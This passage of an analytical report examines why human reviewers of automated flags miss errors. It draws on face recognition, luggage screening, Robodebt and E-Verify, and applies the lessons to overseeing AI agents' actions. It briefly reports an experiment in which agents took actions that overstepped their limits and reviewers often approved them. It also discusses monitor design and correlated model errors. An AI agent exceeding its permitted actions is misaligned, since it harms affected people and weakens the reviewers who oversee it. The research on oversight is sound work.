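White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, studied people checking passport applications for fraud. For each photograph, the software listed the most similar faces in a large passport database, and the reviewer decided which, if any, showed the same person, so most candidates on any list were wrong by design. In the first experiment, participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's faces.

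In the second experiment, passport officers who do this work every day did no better than students. A group of specialist facial examiners, with far more training and experience, outperformed both by 20 percentage points.

The results are consistent with the arrests in Detroit and elsewhere, because the reviewers had to tell apart faces that a computer had chosen for their similarity. They also show that it is risky to assume practice makes a good reviewer. An officer who approves a wrong match seldom learns that it was wrong, so years of work may make officers more confident without making them more accurate.

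### When there is almost nothing to find

People are worse at spotting things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects in simulated luggage, without advice from a machine. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and need more convincing before they report that they've found something.

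For someone reviewing flags, the rare item may be the mistake. Suppose reviewers of 1,000 flags missed errors at the same rates as the volunteers:

| | Half the flags are wrong | 1% of the flags are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 500 | 10 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 465 | 7 |
| Missed | 35 | 3 |

Better software leaves fewer wrong flags overall, but reviewers are more likely to miss each one. Reviewers who do well on a test batch full of errors can't be assumed to do as well when errors are rare.

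The effect works the other way if most flags are wrong. A PNR reviewer who rejects more than four in five matches may come to expect the next one to be false, and clear a dangerous passenger. Rarity cannot explain the approvals in Yan's experiment, because seven of the 18 actions overstepped. If real agents overstep much less often, their users may catch an even smaller share of those actions.

Some evidence suggested that the laboratory results exaggerated the problem. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let searchers correct an answer they had just given, most of the extra misses disappeared, apparently because people had only pressed the wrong key out of habit. But the effect also appeared among newly trained airport screeners and in a hospital.

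In the hospital study, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast screening service's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the patients had cancer, and missed 12%. Because both readings used the same cases, errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain the difference.

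### What makes reviewers better

The facial examiners' results show that some people compare faces much better than others, but not whether selection or training explains the difference. Short courses seem to help little. Towler and colleagues (2019) evaluated professional courses in face comparison and found small benefits at best. Employers would probably do better to test applicants on realistic cases and hire those who score well.

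Reviewers' attitudes toward AI also matter. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 Americans to check an AI's readings of carbon dioxide figures in company reports. The researchers made the first three of the AI's ten suggestions either all correct or all wrong. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Overall accuracy is important because someone who rejected every suggestion would catch every error but also reject every correct reading. Attitudes predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics did.

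**Making disagreement as easy as agreement.** In Beck and colleagues' experiment, some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, which led them to accept more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Michigan's consultants had proposed a similar imbalance, requiring a manager's approval only for disagreeing with the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

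**Explaining the flag.** A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. But explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews. "First and last names match, birth years differ by 12" would have helped a car dealer because the dealer could check it by looking, which isn't possible with a 93% similarity score.

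Explanations may also improve fairness, according to *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), which reports an experiment on parole decisions. The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, a weak measure on its own because people should agree when the AI is right.

*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to give their own answer first. The software saves little work if a reviewer has to examine every case from scratch, so this method suits decisions that are few and serious, such as arrests. Reviewers can't use it when the flag is the only reason they are looking at a case, but they can still record what the evidence shows before seeing the software's score or a colleague's conclusion.

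**Planting test items.** Airports use software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and then immediately tells the screener whether they spotted them. This makes targets less rare and measures each screener's misses. In Evans and colleagues' study, nobody would have known about the missed cancers without the planted test.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier code performed. This feedback may explain part of the improvement, but participants had also had more practice by then. Their confidence hardly changed, so they had apparently not learned to tell when they were likely to be wrong.

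Planted items would suit benefits agencies and AI companies well. An agency could add cases it knows to be innocent to the flags its investigators review, and a company could insert fake requests from its agent to take harmful actions. The items must look real, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests and relax the rest of the time. Someone must also remove them before anyone acts on them. When targets are more common, reviewers tend to miss fewer of them but raise more false alarms, so the right proportion of planted items depends on which error does more harm.

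Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on such tasks or on theory, and describes a gap between the research and how people oversee AI at work. Real reviewers may know the person involved, telephone a colleague, worry about being sued or have 200 more flags to clear that day. Planting test items in their normal workload is one of the few ways to test them under those conditions.

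### Whether a review requirement can do harm

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them, as the experiments suggest. He argued that requiring it anyway gives governments a false sense of security, so they adopt flawed algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

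*Ligue des droits humains* partly fits this description. The judges knew that most matches were wrong and let the system continue because people would check the matches. But the check also protected millions of passengers, if the board's estimate is roughly right. Without it, the authorities would have received over five times as many names. An agency whose reviewers approve nearly everything would be a stronger example for Green.

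He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. The agency would therefore have to test its reviewers before their mistakes could harm anyone.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price share many of Green's concerns but want to keep human review and improve it. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they point out that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A reviewer may also be there to explain the decision, treat the affected person with dignity, slow the process down or take responsibility. A reviewer who does badly in an accuracy test might still do some of these things well. They argue that lawmakers should decide which role the reviewer should play and then regulate the person and the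 machine as one system.

Sterz and colleagues (2024) similarly list four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must have the power to change the outcome, enough information about the system and the case, control over their own attention and behaviour, and suitable intentions. Article 14 covers the first two fairly well but does less to help reviewers who are tired, rushed or rewarded for agreeing with the system.

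These replies don't fully answer Green, because the dignity or friction a reviewer provides is a poor reason to accept an algorithm that is usually wrong. But an agency that abolished the review might keep the algorithm. In Michigan, fraud findings made by computer alone were wrong more often than those an investigator had handled, so keeping the software without the reviewers might do more harm.

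## What the cases share, and what they imply for reviewing AI-triggered actions

In each of these cases, the wrongly flagged person bore the loss first. In about half of them, an institution later paid some of it back.

| Case | Relying person | Record keeper | Legal standard | Who bore the loss | Error rate measured? | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled warrants (*Evans*, *Herring*) | Police officers | Court or sheriff's office | Courts exclude evidence only for serious or systemic police fault | Person arrested | No, only estimates from memory | No known reform |
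| Colorado temporary tags | Kansas trooper | Colorado Bureau of Investigation | Same as for warrants | Driver | No | Colorado added newly issued tags to the database |
| New South Wales bail records | Police officers | Police | No fault needed if the person was not on bail | Young people, then the State | No | Police said they had fixed the records, but a wrong entry led to an arrest in 2018 |
| E-Verify | Employers | Homeland Security and Social Security | Good faith protects the employer | Worker | Yes, an estimated 6% of final flags in 2009 | Clearer notices, direct emails to workers |
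| TransUnion alerts | Car dealer | TransUnion | Reasonable procedures for maximum possible accuracy | Consumers, then TransUnion | No, but the company could not confirm a single alert | Matching by name alone ended in 2013 |
| Michigan fraud findings | Unemployment agency | Same agency | Notice and a hearing before taking property | Claimants, then the state | Only afterwards, when about 70% of reviewed findings proved wrong | Automated findings ended, refunds |
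| Robodebt | Department of Human Services | Same department, using tax records | The government must establish the debt | Benefit recipients, then the government | No known audit | Scheme ended, refunds and compensation |
| Detroit face matches | Detectives | Police analysts | Probable cause, with immunity for officers | People arrested, then the city in Robert Williams's case | No | Police need independent evidence before a line-up or arrest |
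| San Francisco plate reader | Patrol officers | Police | Reasonable suspicion and reasonable force | Driver | No | An appeals court revived her suit |
| Kenwood High gun alert | Principal and police | Omnilert and the school district | No court ruling | Student | No published rate | Annual retraining |
| EU passenger data | Police and border authorities | National passenger data units | Human review before action | Travellers whose wrong matches passed review | Only how often reviewers rejected matches | Clearer criteria and record-keeping |

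People recovered money mainly where they did not have to prove that whoever acted on the flag was careless. New South Wales was liable for detaining people who were not on bail, even if its officers acted honestly. TransUnion had its own duty of accuracy. The Michigan and Australian agencies had taken money they had no right to take.

Even then, payment was slow. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved the extra A$475 million for Robodebt's victims on 23 June 2026. The law firm handling the claims expects to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, almost nine years after the government stopped relying on averages. Late payment also can't undo all the harm. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes people who lost their homes to foreclosure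 and still fail credit checks.

Having to pay for errors did not reliably lead institutions to fix their systems. TransUnion kept its faulty matching for years after losing the Cortez case. E-Verify improved even though the government did not have to pay anyone for its errors. Westat found that the share of authorised workers who first received a wrong tentative flag fell from 0.7% in spring 2005 to 0.3% in spring 2010. It also found that the government had changed the programme partly in response to earlier evaluations. But the rate for noncitizens rose from 1.5% to 2.0%, so measuring errors did not help everyone.

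These cases are also a biased sample. A record keeper that finds and corrects its errors early seldom ends up in court, so some well-run systems may never appear in a court opinion.

### Why a record keeper may leave errors in place

Suppose a sheriff's office could spend $50,000 a year checking its warrants, and this would prevent ten wrongful arrests that each cost the victim $20,000. The checks would prevent $200,000 of harm, four times what they cost. But if the office bears none of that harm, it has no financial reason to pay for them. If one victim in ten recovers the full loss, the office's expected liability is $20,000, so it still saves $30,000 by not checking.

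The office breaks even when a quarter of the victims recover their losses. More generally, a keeper has a financial reason to act only if

share of the harm it pays for > cost of prevention / harm prevented.

Larger awards can make up for a low recovery rate. If only one victim in ten recovers, awards must be 2.5 times the loss to justify the $50,000, and ten times the loss to make the office bear the full harm.

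The share of affected people in New South Wales who received compensation is uncertain. The class action paid just over 50 people. That is about half of those affected if the total was 100, but only 7% if a solicitor's estimate of two wrongful arrests or detentions a week was right. Some others settled separately.

The remedies compare as follows for the sheriff's office, using invented recovery rates:

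| Rule | What the office stands to lose in a year | Enough to justify spending $50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Courts exclude evidence, and one of the ten arrests produces some | One prosecution | Only if the office values that case at more than $50,000 |
| The office pays if the victim proves negligence, and one in ten does | $20,000 | No |
| The office pays without proof of fault, and four in ten recover | $80,000 | Yes |
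| Statutory damages of $1,000, and all ten recover | $10,000 | No |
| The office pays without proof of fault unless it qualifies for a safe harbour | $80,000 if it does not qualify | Yes, if repairs and audits cost less than $80,000 |

Excluding evidence does not help the nine people who were carrying nothing illegal. It is also a weak incentive for a record keeper who does not care about the prosecution, and the good-faith exception weakens it further. Tokson and Gentithes argue in *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception* (2025) that the exception encourages judges to avoid deciding whether the search was lawful. Later victims then have fewer of the precedents they need to overcome qualified immunity.

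Statutory damages suit harms that are small and numerous. If the same $50,000 prevented 1,000 wrong credit alerts that each cost someone $200, the total harm would again be $200,000, but hardly anyone would sue over $200. A successful class action at the statutory minimum of $100 each would cost the company $100,000, which is more than prevention would. *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2022), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a $9 million settlement from which the lawyers could request up to half. Their share reduces what the victims receive, but TransUnion's incentive to prevent errors depends on the total it pays.

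E-Verify's safe harbour does not depend on how accurate the system is, but a safe harbour could reward accurate records as well as good faith. In *How to Ensure Police Database Accuracy*, Schneier quotes law professor Daniel Solove's proposal that courts admit evidence obtained because of a database error only if the database has "reasonable protections and deterrents against errors". A similar rule could protect record keepers from damages if they audit a random sample of their records every year, publish the results, notify the people they flag and correct errors promptly.

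A conditional safe harbour is worth only as much as the liability it removes. An office that expects to pay $20,000 a year in damages will not spend $60,000 on repairs and an audit to qualify, but one that expects to pay $80,000 will. Complete immunity would leave anyone still harmed after the repairs without compensation. A better rule would protect careful record keepers from punitive and statutory damages but still require them to cover people's actual losses.

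### Whether liability would make things worse

A common objection is that people who fear being sued will ignore useful flags. Suppose a fraud flag is correct four times in five, a correct flag saves the public $5,000, and a wrong one costs an innocent person $5,000. Each flag is worth $3,000 on average. But a record keeper that pays for the wrong flags and gains nothing from the correct ones loses $1,000 per flag on average, so it would prefer to issue none.

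Missing fraud can also be very expensive. Bridge Michigan reports that the state's unemployment agency, years after it stopped using automated fraud findings, made more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. That doesn't show that lawsuits had made the agency timid.

The solution is to make the same institution pay for both wrong flags and missed ones. A benefits agency that must cover fraud losses from its own budget and compensate the people it wrongly accuses has a reason to avoid both errors. Liability should also depend on how much harm acting on the flag does. A letter asking a claimant for a payslip does very little harm if the flag is wrong, so an agency could keep sending such letters even if it became more careful about seizing tax refunds.

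Another objection is that record keepers will stop looking for errors or writing them down. This is a serious problem when liability depends on what an institution knew, because an audit then creates evidence against it. If the institution has to pay even without proof of fault, finding an error doesn't increase what it owes for that error and may help it prevent the next one. Individual employees may still hide their mistakes if they expect to be punished, so compensation should not depend on disciplining anyone.

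### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank that gave a misleading picture. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filters. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early news reports blamed human error. Another example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise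 her as a pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. The Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but investigators had traced the fault to its software by the time the public heard about them. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after accidents that attract immediate publicity. AI review could easily create such zones, because the log records who approved an action and when, but may not record the decisions that overloaded the reviewer.

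Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability. Courts in the database cases often did the opposite and excused the officer who made the arrest, which left the loss with the person arrested. The closest legal parallel is the October 2026 ruling on the FBI raid in Atlanta, where the appeals court removed the immunity the agent had won earlier but still shielded the government. But the agent could have read the house number, so he had more control than a typical person in a moral crumple zone.

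*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that allows 96 seconds for each. The book argues that when such a reviewer approves nearly everything, the approvals are evidence that the oversight is badly designed. According to the book, no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person who reviews its actions.

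*Don't blame me* (2026) points out that restricting what reviewers can do may improve safety but leave them with too little control to be truly responsible. An organisation that limits its reviewers in this way should accept more of the responsibility itself.

### Matching the evidence to the harm

A flag that justifies asking someone a question might not justify freezing their account. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on distributing humanitarian aid, proposes a simple rule of this kind. The system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own.

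The rule can be made more precise. An action does more good than harm on average if the odds that the flag is right exceed the harm of acting on a wrong flag divided by the benefit of acting on a right one. Suppose a bank's AI flags accounts for fraud and is right 60% of the time, which means odds of 1.5 to 1. The harm ratios here are invented:

| Action | Harm if wrong, compared with benefit if right | Chance of being right needed | How much extra evidence must raise the odds |
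|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer a question | One tenth | 9% | No extra evidence needed |
| Delay one payment for a day | Equal | 50% | No extra evidence needed |
| Close the account | 9 times | 90% | 6 times |
| Report the customer to the police | 19 times | 95% | About 13 times |

Extra evidence raises the odds that a flag is right sixfold if that evidence is six times as common when the flag is right as when it is wrong. E-Verify's manual search of other databases improved the odds more than sixfold in Homeland Security cases, raising the share of final flags that were correct from about 58% to 90%. A line-up that includes someone the face recognition software selected may hardly change the odds.

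The strongest support for requiring independent evidence therefore comes from Westat's audit and the wrongful arrests in Detroit. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) says that detectives must document evidence other than the match and the line-up before they seek an arrest warrant. Two supervisors must also sign off. The documentation requirement is probably the more useful protection, because three people had already approved the wrong match to Porcha Woodruff.

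### What reviewers need to see and be able to do

Reviewers should see how often flags of the same kind turn out to be right. The staff at Kenwood High would have learned more from a plain count, such as "14 of the last 200 alerts were correct", than from a statement that the software is accurate. The evidence for this recommendation is mostly indirect. Judge Gorsuch's two imaginary sets of number plates show why the figure matters, and physicians' mistakes about the cancer test show that people struggle to calculate it themselves. With a count, reviewers don't have to do the arithmetic, but experiments should test whether this improves their decisions.

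Reviewers also need to know the weaknesses of the particular flag. Detroit's analysts must now record the quality of the image they searched and how many other photographs of the same person in the database the search missed. If the database held five photographs of a suspect and the search found only one, the match is less convincing than it looks. The police must give these records to the prosecutor if they charge anyone, so the information can reach the defence too.

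Reviewers need the authority to refuse, and refusing should be no harder than approving. In one experiment, people accepted more of an AI's wrong suggestions when they had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected. E-Verify staff face a similar imbalance. According to Westat, if they would clear a worker by common sense but the strict matching rules do not allow it, they must refer the case to a supervisor.

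Reviewers who have the authority to question a flag may still not check it. Employers can ask E-Verify for a second check if the name it returns differs from the one they entered, but Westat found that they did so for only 7% of such names. Many had probably not compared the two. Organisations should therefore plant test items among the real flags to find out whether reviewers are checking.

Reviewers also need time. The programmers who caught hidden defects took about 11 minutes on average, including repairs, so ten minutes per proposal is a rough guide. At that rate, 300 proposals would take 50 hours, which is a day's work for eight to nine reviewers at six hours each. An organisation that cannot afford that many reviewers should send fewer proposals for review, by blocking the clearly unacceptable ones and allowing those that could do little harm.

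### Entries that expire and corrections that travel

A record should stop authorising action after a set period unless someone renews it. If a court cancels 20 warrants a year and nobody removes them from the police database, there will be 100 stale entries after five years, assuming that no arrest or audit exposes them. If entries expire after six months, there will never be more than about ten. Isaac Evans's cancelled warrant was 17 days out of date, so a six-month limit would not have helped him, but a limit of a few months might have helped Bennie Dean Herring.

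The cases show that stale entries cause harm, but none tested expiry dates. The obvious risk of expiry dates is that a valid warrant lapses because a clerk is busy. The system could remind the clerk beforehand and, if the clerk still hasn't confirmed the entry, show the officer "unconfirmed, call the court" instead of deleting it. An AI agent's permissions should expire too, so if a user lets an agent spend money on one trip, that approval should end with the trip.

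When someone corrects a record, the correction must reach everyone who received the flag. Police in New South Wales arrested Einpwy Amom three times over the same curfew, and the principal at Kenwood did not learn that the alert had been cancelled before she called for help. The record keeper should log every recipient, send each one the correction and get confirmation that it arrived. Anyone about to take serious action should also check that the flag is still active. An AI agent may have copied the flag into its notes or a message to another agent, so each copy should link to the original entry.

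### Notice, appeal and who pays

People can correct a flag only if they know about it. The best evidence for requiring notice is Westat's estimate that telling every authorised worker how to object would have prevented most of E-Verify's wrong final flags. Institutions should tell people what the flag is, which record caused it and how to challenge it, and should normally give them time to reply before taking serious action. Police sometimes have to delay notice, for example when a suspect might flee, but that reason rarely applies to someone claiming benefits.

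An institution must not do as Michigan did and treat silence as agreement. It should also avoid making compensation depend on people coming forward. Some people in the Ramirez settlement had to file a claim to be paid, and the lawyers expected only about 5% of them to file. The 1,853 people whom TransUnion's own records identified did not have to file a claim.

If a wrong flag causes harm even though the reviewer acted reasonably, the institution that chose the system should pay, because it decides how many cases each reviewer gets, what they can see and whether anyone audits the results. It can also be impossible to find the individual responsible, as Justice Ginsburg pointed out in *Herring* at the U.S. Supreme Court. The clearest precedent is from New South Wales, where the State had to pay even though no one had identified who failed to update the bail records. An institution that pays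 could then recover part of the cost from its supplier by contract.

This rule should not protect people who lie or ignore plain evidence. The two Robodebt officials who misled other public bodies did something different from approving a plausible but wrong flag.

### How many cases an audit needs

If an auditor checks 300 random flags and finds them all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The chance of finding no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true error rate. For 300 cases, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give surgeons a shortcut for estimating this upper limit in samples of more than 30: divide three by the number of cases.

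| Random cases checked, with no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong flags that would mean in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

If the auditor finds three errors in 300 cases, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could be about 2.6%. An auditor who overlooks 30% of errors and finds none in 300 cases can rule out only true rates above about 1.4%.

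A system with a low overall error rate can still work badly for one group. In 2009, E-Verify's overall rate of wrong first flags was low, but the rate among noncitizens who were not permanent residents was 4.2%. If a group makes up a tenth of a 300-case sample, the auditor will check only about 30 of its members, and even if none of those cases contains an error, the group's error rate could still be about 10%. The auditor should deliberately include more people from such groups.

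An audit of only the flagged cases cannot find anyone the system missed, such as the unauthorised workers whom E-Verify cleared. Misses can be hard to find even in a sample of unflagged cases. If the system missed one in every 1,000 people it cleared, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no misses, and a sample of 3,000 still has a 5% chance. Auditors can save work by sampling more heavily from cases that scored just below the threshold for a flag, as long as they correct for this when estimating the miss rate.

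### Where AI differs from a database

Warrant clerks in different counties mostly make different mistakes, but AI models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for differences in accuracy.

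This makes a second AI a poor source of corroboration. If *N* models make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), errors by copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different companies' models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By the same formula, the three together would be worth about 1.2 independent models. Companies have since released newer models, so these figures may be out of date, but the link with accuracy gives little reason to expect that better models will fail more independently. A reviewer should look for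 evidence of a different kind, such as a phone call, a payslip or a fingerprint.

Correlated errors can also affect the same person at one institution after another. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each chose an AI model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if every employer had picked applicants at random. Part of this gap is reasonable, because every employer should rank a weak applicant low. But an applicant whom the models wrongly reject will have trouble getting an interview anywhere. Shared errors can also be easier to correct, because fixing one model can correct thousands of decisions at once, whereas fixing one county's warrant file helps only that county.

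An audit of 300 cases provides little evidence about a model that has since replaced the audited one. A wrong warrant stays wrong until someone edits it, but a software update can introduce new errors overnight. The organisation should record which version produced each flag, rerun a fixed set of old cases after every update and then draw a new random sample. At ten minutes a case, reviewing 300 new cases would take 50 hours, which is manageable for most organisations whose systems can freeze accounts or trigger arrests. The organisation should also tell reviewers about updates, because what they learned about when to distrust the old version may mislead them about the new one.

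A high volume of cases can overwhelm reviewers, but it also makes error rates much easier to measure. A police officer may see a few warrant hits in a month, whereas a system that produces 300 proposals a day generates enough cases for a useful audit in one day. AI systems can also keep an exact log of what they received and did, which is better evidence than a clerk's memory, but the organisation still has to find out which decisions were right.

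The comparison is weakest when a system acts before anyone reviews its decision. Under the good-faith test in *Herring*, courts consider whether a reasonably well trained officer would have known that the search was illegal. When an AI agent sends a message or seizes a payment by itself, there may be no officer or reviewer whose conduct a court could judge by that standard. Courts would then have to look at what the institution knew and how it designed the system, as happened to some extent in the lawsuits over Michigan's automated findings. This is another reason to make the institution responsible.

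Review after the action protects people only if someone can undo the harm. An agent could delay a payment for an hour and let a reviewer release it, but it should not delete the only copy of a file or report someone to the police before a person checks. A possible gun at a school may not leave time for a full review, so the system can immediately alert trained staff and lock a door, and someone can look at the image before armed officers confront a student.
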